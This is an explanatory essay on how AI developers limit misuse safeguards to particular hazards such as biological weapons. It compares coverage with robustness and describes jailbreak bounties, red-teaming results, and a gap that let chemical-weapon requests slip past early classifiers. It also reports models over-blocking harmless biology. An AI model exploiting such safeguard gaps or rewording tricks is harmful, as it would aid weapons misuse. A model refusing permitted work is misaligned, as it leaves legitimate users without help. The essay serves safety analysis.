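# Limiting AI Misuse Safeguards to Particular Hazards, and What That Means for Claims of Robustness

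## What does it mean to limit a safeguard to one kind of hazard?

Misuse safeguards are measures that artificial intelligence (AI) developers take to keep people from using their models to do harm. Most of these models are large language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT. Because they have so many uses, they can cause many kinds of harm. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft government guideline, covers harms including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, and sexual images of children or of real people who did not consent.

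Developers do not guard against all hazards equally. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), in which the research organisation FAR.AI tested seven commercial models, identified biological weapons and offensive hacking as the two areas where developers had put the most effort into safeguards.

A hazard domain is a class of harm that a developer or tester treats as one unit, and its boundaries are partly a choice. The U.S. AI Safety Institute covers chemical and biological misuse together in one appendix and cyber misuse in another. Timm and colleagues separate chemical from biological weapons, combine radiological with nuclear ones, and add explosives, which turns CBRN into CBRNE. Limiting a safeguard to one kind of hazard means building, tuning and testing it for one such domain, and leaving the others to whatever other protection exists.

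### The layers of protection

The broadest protection is the usage policy, the written rules that a customer accepts. Anthropic's baseline standard, reproduced in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), requires the policy to restrict at least those uses that threaten humanity's existence or do direct and severe harm to individuals. A company can extend the policy to another harm by adding a sentence, but the policy does not block any use on its own.

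Refusal training builds such rules into the model itself. Developers fine-tune the model on examples of requests it should decline, then reward the kinds of answers that human raters prefer. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), a brief from the industry's own safety body, describes this process. Refusals can also cover many harms, but the U.S. AI Safety Institute called current safeguards brittle, noting, for example, that a model trained to decline harmful requests will often comply when someone rewords them or adds text around them.

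Safety classifiers are separate AI systems that check a model's inputs or outputs and block or reroute whatever they classify as hazardous. In the version built at Anthropic and described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), one classifier checks the user's whole prompt. Another scores the answer as the model produces it and cuts it off once the score passes a set limit. Both learn from examples that a language model generates from a "constitution", a list of written rules on allowed and blocked content. The later *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses classifiers that check the answer together with the question. A first screen that needs little compute passes only suspicious exchanges to a second check that needs more. When run silently on real traffic, this system flagged 0.05% of exchanges.

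Developers tend to build classifiers one domain at a time. Anthropic made a separate classifier for nuclear weapons from a list of warning signs that the US National Nuclear Security Administration supplied. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists four areas in which classifiers may intervene for its Fable 5 models, released in 2026: offensive hacking, a large share of dual-use biology (work useful for both legitimate and harmful ends), attempts to copy the model through its answers, and a few tasks in building frontier language models. The list does not include scams or influence operations. Each classifier uses computing power and blocks some harmless requests, so developers have a reason to limit how many they use.

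Monitoring after the fact covers a wider range of hazards. Offline systems can run slower, more accurate checks because no user is waiting, though Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) acknowledges that they cannot intervene immediately. Investigators can also look for patterns across many conversations that each seem innocent. Anthropic (2026) described misuse it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biology, conventional weapons and the copying of models. The Fable list has no classifier for several of these areas.

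Finally, developers can use account checks to control who may use what, such as by screening out users in sanctioned countries or asking for proof of identity. These checks can also loosen protection. Anthropic manually vets some organisations and then exempts them from certain classifier blocks, but continues to monitor them.

AI companies have not agreed on one full set of safeguard layers. In July 2025, the Frontier Model Forum found that every member company's safety framework included refusal training and automated monitoring of inputs and outputs, but only some included custom-trained classifiers. It still considered identity verification experimental. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey from August 2026, adds two pre-release practices, filtering dangerous material out of the training data and testing the model's abilities.

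### Four scopes and one chemical request

The scope of a safeguard is the set of hazards, uses, users and products that its developer means it to cover. When somebody describes a model as "protected against CBRN misuse", they could be referring to any of at least four scopes, which may differ. For example, in May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of stronger protections that it had not applied to any model before. Suppose a user then asks the model for help making a poisonous gas to release into a crowd.

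The usage policy forbids this. Mass poisoning is direct and severe harm to individuals on any reading.

The request also falls within the scope of the capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards. Anthropic's threshold concerned models able to "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific education in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The threshold applies to models rather than individual requests, but this user wants the kind of help it covers, since it includes chemical weapons.

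In the main text of its announcement, Anthropic described classifiers trained on harmful and harmless "CBRN-related prompts and completions". In a footnote to the full report, it added that the classifiers were at first "focused exclusively on biological weapons", and that it was considering extending them to some other CBRN threats. So a request about poison gas would pass these classifiers unless they blocked it by accident.

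By Anthropic's account, the tests of the deployed classifiers did not cover chemical requests either. The coverage tests before release used harmful biology-related queries. A bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws of a stated kind, offered $1,500 to $26,000 for "universal CBRN jailbreaks of our real-time defenses". But those defences monitored only for biology, so a user who obtained a chemical answer would not have bypassed them.

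Anthropic's largest public exercise in red-teaming (attacking a system with permission, to find its weaknesses) used questions about chemical weapons. It tested earlier classifiers trained to block chemical content, and Anthropic stressed that these were not the ones it had put into production. The exercise provided evidence about the method, which the deployed product, Claude Opus 4, used for biology. A reader could wrongly conclude from the results that chemical requests to Claude Opus 4 met the company's best defence.

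The model would very probably have refused a blunt request like this one, because Anthropic trains its models to refuse dangerous CBRN requests. The difference between chemical and biological requests matters when a user knows how to get around refusals. A classifier can still block that user's biological request, but the only remaining safeguard against the chemical request is the chance that someone notices it afterwards.

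Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now sets weapons thresholds for chemical and biological weapons together and doesn't mention radiological or nuclear ones. Blocked chemistry requests to Fable 5 go to a less capable model, so some classifier evidently catches at least some of them, and the poison-gas request might be among those. The bounties that Anthropic ran between April and September 2026, with eight set questions, still tested only its biological weapons classifiers. A chemical request that was neither blocked nor tested in 2025 may now be blocked, but those bounties give no evidence of how robust the block is.

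### What "universal" means

A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. Some jailbreaks work on one question but not on others. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work on most harmful questions within a domain.

According to Sharma and colleagues, a model can lift a novice to something like expert ability only if it gives reliable answers, because the novice cannot check them, helps with nearly all of the many steps, and goes into specifics. Anthropic expects that someone building the kind of weapon it has in mind would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so on this view one leaked answer is a flaw in the safeguard but not yet the failure it is meant to prevent.

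In the public exercise with chemical questions, getting past the classifiers once was much easier than getting past them on every question. On the first question, 339 people succeeded. Only four did so on all eight, after an estimated 50 hours of work on average.

A "universal" jailbreak is therefore one that works on most questions within one domain, whereas an ordinary reader would expect it to work on everything the model refuses. Sharma and colleagues define it by its success on "the vast majority of queries in a specific domain", Cunningham and colleagues refer to a majority of target queries in a domain, and Anthropic's safeguards report uses the phrase "universal within the domain".

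Timm and colleagues attacked each model with 72 harmful requests in each of five domains, and called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain. Under this definition, a jailbreak that works for explosives counts as universal even if it is useless for biology. The universal jailbreaks they found by combining known tricks at random tended to work in only one domain, while those put together by an experienced red-teamer more often worked in three or more.

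Cunningham and colleagues report more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming in which no attack got their final system to answer all eight target questions about CBRN weapons in as much detail as an undefended model would. This is strong evidence that the system is robust on those questions, but it doesn't show whether the system is robust against other hazards, such as malware.

### Coverage and robustness

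A safeguard's coverage is the share of hazardous requests in a domain that it recognises when nobody disguises them. Its robustness is how well it works when someone is trying to get past it. The two sound alike, but a safeguard can easily be strong in one and weak in the other.

Some official definitions of robustness combine two properties. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), counts a safeguard as robust when malicious users cannot get the dangerous capability out of the model, for instance because the model refuses harmful tasks and also resists jailbreaks. That is a sensible goal, and it needs both properties, but a tester who measures only resistance to jailbreaks does not learn whether the model refuses harmful tasks in the first place.

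Two hypothetical classifiers show the difference. A tester has 100 hazardous requests that together cover a whole domain, and sends each one first in plain words and then in disguise.

| | Blocked in plain words | Blocked in disguise |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 95 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Classifier B | 40 of 100 | 39 of 100 |

Classifier A covers the whole domain but has almost no robustness, because a simple trick defeats it. Classifier B covers only part of the domain but is very robust within that part. If *c* is the coverage and *r* is the share of recognised requests that stay blocked under attack, then *c* × *r* is the share of all requests in the domain that stay blocked under attack, provided the disguise does not make missed requests easier to spot. For B, that share is 0.40 × 0.975, or 39%.

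If a red team draws its test questions only from the 40 that B recognises, it will truthfully report that B blocked 97.5% of attacks. An attacker interested in the other 60 needs no jailbreak, because B does not block those requests. More attacks on the same 40 questions will not reveal this gap, however skilled the attackers are.

Anthropic measured coverage and robustness separately before it released Claude Opus 4. For coverage, the classifiers blocked 64.6% of the items in WMDP, a public question set used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge, and 72.3% of those in the Virology Capabilities Test. They also blocked all of the queries from an internal trial on planning a biological attack. For robustness, Anthropic applied a variety of known jailbreak techniques to 25 biology questions that it classed as harmful. This produced about 10,000 test items, of which the classifiers blocked 99.7%.

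The two lower figures look worse than they are. Anthropic had not expected to block everything in the public sets, because those sets deliberately omit the most dangerous questions, and a classifier with a narrow target should let some of the rest through. The 99.7% also needs careful interpretation. All 25 questions came from the area the classifiers were meant to cover, so the figure measures *r* but not *c*. By design, the same classifiers had close to zero coverage of chemical weapons, so the user who wanted poison gas in May 2025 did not have to get past a classifier.

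## Why do developers guard biology more heavily than chemistry and other hazards?

Anthropic knew that its first classifiers left out chemical weapons, and other companies also put biology first. By July 2025 every safety framework from a leading developer mentioned biological risk, according to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), which drew on a collection kept by the evaluation group METR.

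Developers have several reasons for this priority, but only some of them favour biology over chemistry. The others explain why a company with limited means has to choose one hazard to guard first, and they would apply equally to chemistry.

### The worst case

Developers guard biology more heavily mainly because biological attacks could be more severe. An infectious agent can spread from the people attacked to people the attacker never came near, so the harm can keep growing after the attack is over. A chemical agent doesn't spread this way, so an attacker who wants more casualties needs more of it or more attacks. In its *Risk Report* (February 2026), Anthropic argued that chemical attackers would probably have to carry out many smaller attacks to reach a catastrophic scale, which would give others a chance to detect them before then. In a footnote to its *Preparedness Framework* (2025),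 OpenAI also says that biological threats could be more severe than chemical ones, which is why it tests for biological capabilities first.

Anthropic used natural pandemics to illustrate the worst case, citing estimates that COVID-19 caused 7 to 13 million excess deaths and trillions of dollars in lost output. No terrorist attack has come near this, and Anthropic describes past chemical and biological terrorist attacks as rare, with limited casualties. The pandemic figures are good evidence of what a contagious pathogen can do once it is spreading, but they provide little evidence about whether a small group with a chatbot could start an outbreak.

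The severity argument also doesn't apply equally to all biological threats. Anthrax rarely passes from person to person, and toxins such as ricin are not contagious, so the harm from an attack with either would grow much as it does in a chemical attack. Anthropic says it prioritizes biological threats "with pandemic potential", a narrower category than biology as a whole.

Hacking, fraud and propaganda rank lower for partly different reasons. Anthropic notes that defenders can protect computer systems more easily than they can protect people from chemical or biological weapons, and that an attack with such weapons may come without warning. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its legal duties, argues that monitoring a model after release is a better way to address influence operations than testing it beforehand. That is reasonable for a campaign that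 takes weeks and leaves traces on the developer's servers.

Hacking is the hazard most likely to change this order. OpenAI has announced that it cannot rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the top level in its framework. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower. The 2025 version of the framework called for a halt to further development at the critical level until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards.

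### How much a model adds

Developers also care about uplift, the ability a person gains from a model beyond what other tools would give. Anthropic argued that laboratory materials and equipment have become cheaper and more standardised, and so easier to obtain. Lack of knowledge is then a larger part of what holds an attacker back, and a model can supply knowledge.

Anthropic tested part of this argument in controlled trials. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and biodefence experts graded the plans. According to the Risk Report, participants with only the internet averaged 25%, those who also had Claude Sonnet 4 with its safeguards removed averaged 42%, and those with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, about 2.5 times the internet-only score. That was below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8 times for requiring ASL-3 protections, and every plan still had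 critical failures, but the company applied the protections as a precaution.

Someone with a written plan still has a lot to do before they have a working weapon. In 2024 Anthropic ran a pilot in which eight people carried out basic biology procedures in a real laboratory, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic saw no sign of uplift. It also noticed that both groups did surprisingly well, and took this as a hint that hands-on skill may be less of a barrier than many experts had suggested. The pilot was too small, and its tasks too basic, to settle either point.

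The bigger gap is in the evidence on chemistry. The Risk Report presents a table of results as measuring "chemical and biological weapons capabilities", but every test in it is about biology. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document for a model released in August 2025, lists five evaluations under "Biological and Chemical", and all five are biological too. These results suggest that models can help with planning a biological attack, but they don't show that models help more with biology than with chemistry, so they don't justify ranking biology higher.

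AI advice might still make more difference in biology than with other hazards, because biological work has many steps that can go wrong and an adviser could help with them. But a novice can fail at those steps even with good advice, so a model that helps with most of them may still not enable anyone to finish the work.

### Costs, staff and computing

Every classifier blocks some harmless work, and classifiers have blocked a lot of it in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. In February 2026, Anthropic had already arranged for one large life sciences company to use up to 10,000 exemptions from its classifiers, according to the Risk Report.

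Chemistry also has many legitimate users, from students to people who make paint or pesticides. Classifiers can block their harmless work, which is a reason to keep each classifier narrow and to think hard before adding another. But it is a reason to guard biology more heavily than chemistry only if a chemical classifier would block more harmless work than a biological one for each dangerous request it stopped.

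Limited staff and computing power also lead developers to concentrate on biology. By February 2026, Anthropic was offering up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and its bounty programme had averaged more than 100 active participants a month, all working on the same eight biological questions. A chemical programme would need its own questions, grading method and specialists.

Anthropic has to ration effort even within biology. It no longer runs expensive uplift trials on its most capable models, which get the stronger safeguards on the basis of cheaper automated tests. It saves the trials for weaker models when it is unsure whether they need those safeguards. It has also put less emphasis on offline monitoring because the results were not useful enough to act on. Scarcity explains why a developer has to prioritize some hazards, but the developer still needs the severity argument to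 decide which ones. The scarcity argument also weakens as classifiers get cheaper to run.

Anthropic also argues that keeping the target narrow gives fewer people a motive to look for jailbreaks. Most people who try to get around a model's refusals are not trying to build a weapon. They may want sexual content or an uncensored story, or just enjoy the challenge. If the toughest safeguard doesn't affect them, they have no reason to attack it or publish ways around it.

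The public record fits this argument. Anthropic observed that many universal jailbreaks against ordinary refusals are widely known. Between May 2025 and February 2026, however, it learned of no public universal jailbreak against its upgraded classifiers. But we would also expect this if the classifiers were simply harder to beat, and Anthropic acknowledged that its searches of private forums might have missed some jailbreaks.

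Even if the argument is right, it supports narrow targets in general. A classifier that blocked only chemical weapons work would annoy very few people. One that blocks nearly all of biology gives many honest biologists a reason to look for a way around it, so the argument barely applied to Fable 5 at its launch.

### How the frameworks name the domains

A safety framework is a company's published account of which dangerous abilities it looks for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI and Anthropic both first grouped all four types of CBRN weapon (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) together and later narrowed the group. In its first framework, from December 2023, OpenAI tracked CBRN threats as one category. The 2025 version replaced that category with "Biological and Chemical".

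According to its version history (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic added a second CBRN threshold in March 2025 for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes. A complete rewrite in February 2026 dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from the thresholds and divided chemical and biological weapons into those already known and those that are novel.

| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the model must be able to do |
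|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025: CBRN | People with a basic scientific education | Significantly assist in obtaining, producing or deploying a CBRN weapon |
| Anthropic, July 2026: known chemical or biological weapons | People with a basic technical education | Significantly help to create or obtain, and deploy, a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic, July 2026: novel chemical or biological weapons | A well-funded team, for example one with recent PhDs and millions of dollars | Stand in for one of the few leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit |
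| OpenAI, April 2025: High | Novices with a basic technical background | Give meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat |
| OpenAI, April 2025: Critical | Experts, or no one at all | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or complete the making of a biological threat without human intervention |

Anthropic's 2025 threshold covered any chemical weapon. The 2026 threshold has "chemical" in its name but covers only weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage, and Anthropic believes that it would usually take multiple chemical attacks to cause that much damage. A model that could help someone gas one railway carriage might therefore stay below the new threshold.

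The threshold for novel weapons concerns harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic revised it in May 2026, saying it aimed to track the threat more closely. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), an article about the company's August risk report, the earlier wording covered AI that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers, and the new wording covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic says its models do not meet the new threshold but may already give these attackers significant uplift, so they might well have met the old one.

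OpenAI's category also doesn't fully match its name. The High level covers known biological *or chemical* threats, but in the GPT-5 document OpenAI described its "defined threshold" as meaningfully helping a novice to create "severe biological harm". OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 could do this, and treated the model as High mainly to prepare for later versions.

Using biology to represent the whole category is harmless if models become dangerous in biology first. The biological tests then trigger safeguards for chemistry as well, perhaps earlier than necessary, and OpenAI has promised to build safeguards against both. But the biological tests won't detect the danger if models become dangerous in chemistry first.

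Neither company puts a number on its threshold for helping novices. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objected that the High level could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. Without a number, a test score can't show whether a model has crossed the threshold.

The other large American developers use different labels. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 kept the full CBRN group. Meta's framework of February 2025 grouped chemical and biological risks together, and xAI's framework of August 2025 grouped chemical and biological weapons. The widest label in a company's documents is often a poor guide to where its effort goes. In its legal document, for example, OpenAI returns to the CBRN label but explains that it mainly builds safeguards against biological and chemical threats and puts biological testing first.

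### Why nuclear and radiological threats are handled apart

Developers leave nuclear threats out of their main thresholds for reasons other than severity, since few people would argue that a nuclear weapon is less severe than a chemical one.

Anthropic argues that knowledge can speed up the development of chemical and biological weapons much more than that of nuclear or radiological ones, where the harder problem is getting materials such as enriched uranium.

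OpenAI agrees about the materials and also points to secrecy. The expertise needed to build a working nuclear weapon is extensive and classified, so OpenAI concludes that nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting. A company can't hire weapons designers to write test questions as freely as it can hire virologists, and its own staff may not be allowed to know whether a model's answer is right.

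This helps to explain why OpenAI's 2025 framework lists "Nuclear and Radiological" only as a research category, a group that needs more study before OpenAI tracks it. OpenAI fully tracks a hazard only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what older tools allowed, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI doesn't specify which test the nuclear and radiological category failed, but measurability is the obvious candidate. If so, a company's list of domains partly reflects what its staff can measure.

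The secrecy argument is weaker for radiological weapons, which scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion and so need neither fissile material nor a secret design. The better reasons for ranking them lower are that radioactive material is hard to get and that the harm stays fairly local, as it does with most chemical weapons.

Governments can fill part of the gap. Anthropic is working with the US Department of Energy to check its assessment of nuclear risks. The department's National Nuclear Security Administration supplied the warning signs for Anthropic's nuclear classifier. This way, people with the secret knowledge decide what the classifier should look for, and the company builds it.

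As a result, Anthropic has a classifier for nuclear weapons but no nuclear threshold. Its current policy has no threshold for hacking either, although Fable 5's classifiers may intervene there. In May 2025, chemical weapons had a threshold but no classifier. Someone who wants to know what a company protects against needs to check both its thresholds and its classifiers.

### An expected-harm example

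Severity matters only in combination with likelihood. The usual way to combine them is to multiply the chance of an event by the harm it would do, which gives the expected harm. The numbers below are invented to show how the calculation works.

| Invented scenario | Chance in a year | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological attack | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 10 |
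| Chemical attack | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Chemical attack, if more likely | 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 10 |

In the first two rows, the chemical attack is 100 times as likely, but the biological attack is 1,000 times as deadly, so expected deaths from the biological attack are ten times as high. In the third row, the chemical attack is ten times as likely as before, so expected deaths from the two attacks are equal. If the chance of a chemical attack were 1 in 50, its expected deaths would be twice as high as those from the biological attack. With these death tolls, biology ranks first only if a chemical attack is less than 1,000 times as likely as a biological one.

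A safeguard on a model can remove only the risk that the model adds, which makes the calculation harder still. Suppose a model raises the chance of the biological attack by half and doubles the chance of the chemical one. It then adds 5 expected deaths from the biological attack. It adds 1 from the chemical attack if the chance of that attack started at 1 in 1,000, or 10 if it started at 1 in 100. The larger added risk could therefore come from either attack, depending on the chemical attack's starting chance, which nobody has measured.

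In its May 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic wrote that the risk of AI helping someone to build a CBRN weapon "cannot be quantified in a way that is grounded in solid real-world statistics". According to The Next Web, in August 2026 Anthropic raised its verbal estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low", after finding a large group of contractors whose conversations the biological classifiers had not covered.

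Records of actual misuse help only a little in answering this question. Anthropic's report on the misuse it disrupted up to August 2026 has a category for biology but none for chemical weapons. This could mean that fewer people ask about chemical weapons, but Anthropic chose cases that were notable and new, and a company that watches biology most closely will find more misuse there.

Someone who favors guarding biology first could reply that expected deaths understate the worst outcomes. A pandemic that killed a million people would also close schools, wreck economies and strain governments, which a thousand separate attacks over many years might not do. Smaller attacks also give society a chance to learn. The critique of OpenAI's framework made a related point about misuse in general: people will probably see small incidents before large ones happen. A developer that keeps a model on its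 own servers can then withdraw it. This is more reassuring for chemistry than for contagious pathogens, because the first successful release of a pathogen could be the large incident.

### The case for chemistry

The best evidence against guarding biology more heavily than chemistry comes from Aum Shinrikyo, a well-funded Japanese religious movement that tried both chemical and biological weapons. In March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing at least 13 people and sending thousands to hospital. Its earlier attempts to use anthrax and botulinum toxin caused no known deaths.

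Some chemical attacks may also need fewer steps than a biological one, and so less help from a model, but developers designed their best safeguards around long projects. In Anthropic's public exercise with chemical questions, 339 people got past the classifiers once and four did so every time. If one or two answers were enough for an attack, the 339 would be the figure to worry about. Anthropic accepts that its protection is weaker against threats that need only a little guidance, but considers them less likely than those it has focused on.

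Official definitions of severe harm can also exclude attacks of this kind. OpenAI's 2025 framework counted harm as severe only if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The threshold in its legal document is much lower, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. The Tokyo attack killed too few people to meet either threshold for deaths.

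Aum Shinrikyo's record also supports the developers, though. The group had money, trained chemists and years to prepare, yet its worst chemical attack killed fewer than 20 people. That fits Anthropic's view that chemical weapons are less likely to cause catastrophe on the scale of biological ones. The group's failed biological attempts also support guarding biology more heavily, if the group lacked skills that a model might now provide.

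There is also a tension in the argument from fewer steps. If an attack needs little help, a determined group may manage without a model, in which case a safeguard on the model prevents less. But a little help could still have a large effect if it kept the group from making its one serious mistake. Only trials on chemical tasks, like those Anthropic has run for biology, could show how much difference a model makes.

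For a company that can afford only one strong classifier, I'd expect most readers to accept biology as the better bet.

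## How is dual-use work sorted into allowed, restricted and blocked?

A developer that wants to prevent biological misuse has to decide which biology requests to block. Almost nobody who asks a model about viruses is planning an attack, and the same laboratory method can help make a vaccine or a weapon. Developers therefore write taxonomies that sort requests by how much harm they could enable and how much legitimate use they have. Most taxonomies have three levels: work allowed for anyone, work restricted to people the developer has checked, and work blocked for practically everyone.

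### Building a taxonomy step by step

Sorting starts with a threat model, an account of who might attack, how, and where an AI model could help them. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety document for a version of ChatGPT that browses the web and runs code, describes how OpenAI chose scenarios that were plausible, gave AI a central role and led to enough harm to matter. OpenAI settled on two pathways. In one, a novice uses the model to acquire or create a known biological threat and deploy it. In the other, the model helps an expert create, modify and deploy one.

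The next step is to list the tasks an attacker would have to complete. OpenAI and its outside experts worked through how somebody might obtain or alter a known respiratory virus, and collected dozens of techniques. They called a step critical if failing at it would badly delay or deter the attacker, several kinds of attacker would face it, and AI could help a lot with it. Semi-critical steps are common ones that AI helps with but some attackers could skip. A step that every attacker must complete doesn't need a rule if AI can't help with it.

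Developers need outside experts to help sort dual-use work, because few of their own staff know how weapons programmes fail. Anthropic consulted people with biosecurity experience from the consulting firm Deloitte, the research organisation SecureBio and elsewhere. They reinforced its view that an attacker would need many answers over a long period, which affected what it chose to block. Anthropic doesn't intend its ASL-3 safeguards to block single, commonly available facts, such as the chemical formula of sarin, although it says they often do.

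The developer can then sort uses of the model into groups. Anthropic used three: prohibited uses, uses that could be permissible but are also relevant to its threat models, and clearly permissible uses. These groups make up the constitution of its classifiers. The permissible uses need as much care as the prohibited ones, because a classifier trained only on dangerous examples might well learn to block every mention of a virus.

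Anthropic then generated training examples for each of the three groups. The classifiers learn the written rules only through these examples, so the rules they enforce on users can differ from the written ones. The Frontier Model Forum lists this as a weakness of the method, since a classifier may misinterpret its constitution.

That is why the last step, correcting the borderline cases, never really ends. OpenAI's system for ChatGPT agent had a fast classifier that picked out anything about biology and a slower reasoning model, the monitor, that assigned it to a category in the taxonomy. To test the monitor, OpenAI collected hard cases, including jailbreaks that had got past an earlier version and requests near the line between low-risk and high-risk work. Biology experts labelled each one by hand. The monitor caught 84% of the content it should have caught, and 65% of what it flagged was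 flagged correctly. OpenAI had accepted more false alarms in order to catch more. Because the test set was deliberately difficult, these figures don't give the error rates for ordinary users.

Testers find other mistakes. Sixteen red-teamers with relevant PhDs sent OpenAI 179 submissions, of which 25 were complaints that the model had been too cautious about safe biology. Sixteen submissions scored above OpenAI's internal limits for biological risk. OpenAI either fixed the problem or decided on review that its policy allowed the content. Developers can also correct mistakes by rewriting the rules. In 2026, Anthropic rewrote the constitution for Fable 5's biology classifier to spell out harmless uses, then retrained the classifier.

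Some borderline cases have no correct answer. OpenAI acknowledges that experts don't fully agree about dual-use technologies, so its policy will sometimes conflict with an expert's judgement. OpenAI deals with this by leaning towards refusal.

### What the older lists sort by

Governments have been sorting dangerous work for decades, and AI developers borrow from their lists. But each list answers a different question.

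The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lists chemicals in three schedules, ranked by the danger they pose as weapons and by how much peaceful use they have. Sarin is in Schedule 1, for chemicals with little or no peaceful use. Phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War that factories now use to make plastics, is in Schedule 3. The schedules determine what governments must declare and what inspectors look at. The ban itself covers any toxic chemical that someone holds for use as a weapon, whether or not it is on a schedule.

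A list of substances can also become outdated. In March 2018, attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. The treaty's members agreed in 2019 to add that family of chemicals to Schedule 1, and the change took effect in June 2020. Until then, a classifier that recognised only scheduled chemicals would have missed them.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, sorts work by purpose rather than by a list of agents. A country may keep pathogens and toxins for vaccines, medicine or defence, but only in kinds and amounts that such work justifies. A rule about purpose doesn't go out of date when someone invents a new agent, but somebody has to judge the purpose. A model has little evidence of purpose beyond what the user types, and the user can lie.

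Export-control and select-agent lists mostly sort work by the agent involved. The Australia Group, an informal group of governments, keeps common lists of the pathogens, toxins, chemicals and equipment whose export its members control. In the United States, laboratories must register with the government to hold "select agents", which are pathogens and toxins that officials consider especially dangerous. Such lists work well for shipments and stored samples, because a laboratory either has the organism or doesn't, but they work less well for conversations. A nurse who asks about the symptoms of anthrax names a select agent, and someone who wants help getting around a safety check may not name any organism.

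US policy on dual-use research of concern sorts research by type of experiment. The 2012 version covered seven kinds of experiment, such as those that could make an agent spread more easily or make a vaccine less effective, on 15 named pathogens and toxins. The government widened the policy in 2024, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. Sorting by experiment is probably the closest approach to what an AI developer needs, since people mostly ask models for help doing something. But a university committee can read the whole proposal and question the scientist, whereas a classifier may have only one paragraph and a fraction of a second.

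### Ricin, and where biology stops

Much of the line between biology and chemistry is convention, as toxins show. Ricin, a poison from castor beans, could be called biological because a living plant makes it. But it isn't contagious, so as a weapon it behaves like a chemical.

Ricin falls under two treaties. The Biological Weapons Convention covers toxins however they are made, and the Chemical Weapons Convention lists ricin in Schedule 1, along with the shellfish poison saxitoxin. The United States also lists ricin as a select agent. Abrin, a similar toxin from a different plant, is a select agent too but is not in any of the chemical schedules, although the general ban on toxic weapons still applies to it.

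An AI developer that guards biology more heavily than chemistry has to decide which category ricin falls under, and its criteria may give different answers. Ricin is a toxin that doesn't spread from person to person, so it belongs with the chemicals if the developer guards biology because infections spread, but with the pathogens if the developer copies the select-agent list. Anthropic's first classifiers covered only biological weapons, and it isn't clear from that alone whether they blocked questions about ricin.

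OpenAI's document has a similar gap, because its definition of high-risk biology refers to a "self-replicating biological agent", which leaves out toxins. Yet when OpenAI tested whether ChatGPT agent could help novices, one of the two quizzes was about the toxin abrin. The other was about anthrax, and the model didn't improve scores on either quiz by the large margin that the test was designed to detect. OpenAI may well block requests about toxins under its rules on weaponization or under details it hasn't published, but readers can't tell from the public definition alone.

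### BioTIER

Most developers don't publish enough of their taxonomies for outsiders to test a model against them. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) wrote their own taxonomy instead. SecureBio, which produced the work, also advises AI companies on biological risk, and several of those companies helped pay for it.

BioTIER is a set of 542 prompts. Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote them by hand, and each prompt had to pass three rounds of review and receive unanimous approval. The prompts fall into three tiers, each with a recommendation about who should get an answer.

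| Tier | Prompts | What it contains | Who should get answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | The narrow set of topics with the highest risk, such as getting around the screening of DNA orders | Nobody, apart from specially vetted people who test safeguards |
| Biomedical dual-use research of concern | 149 | Research methods with real scientific value and notable potential for misuse | Verified scientists whose institutions oversee them |
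| Related Biology | 144 | Ordinary biology, and general questions about risky subjects | Everyone |

Ten of the third tier's 24 themes are deliberately close to the boundary, such as the history of biological weapons programmes or how vaccines work. A model that refuses whenever a topic sounds alarming will fail on them. Marshall and colleagues also varied the tone and directness of the dangerous prompts, so that a model couldn't do well just by reacting to words like "weaponization".

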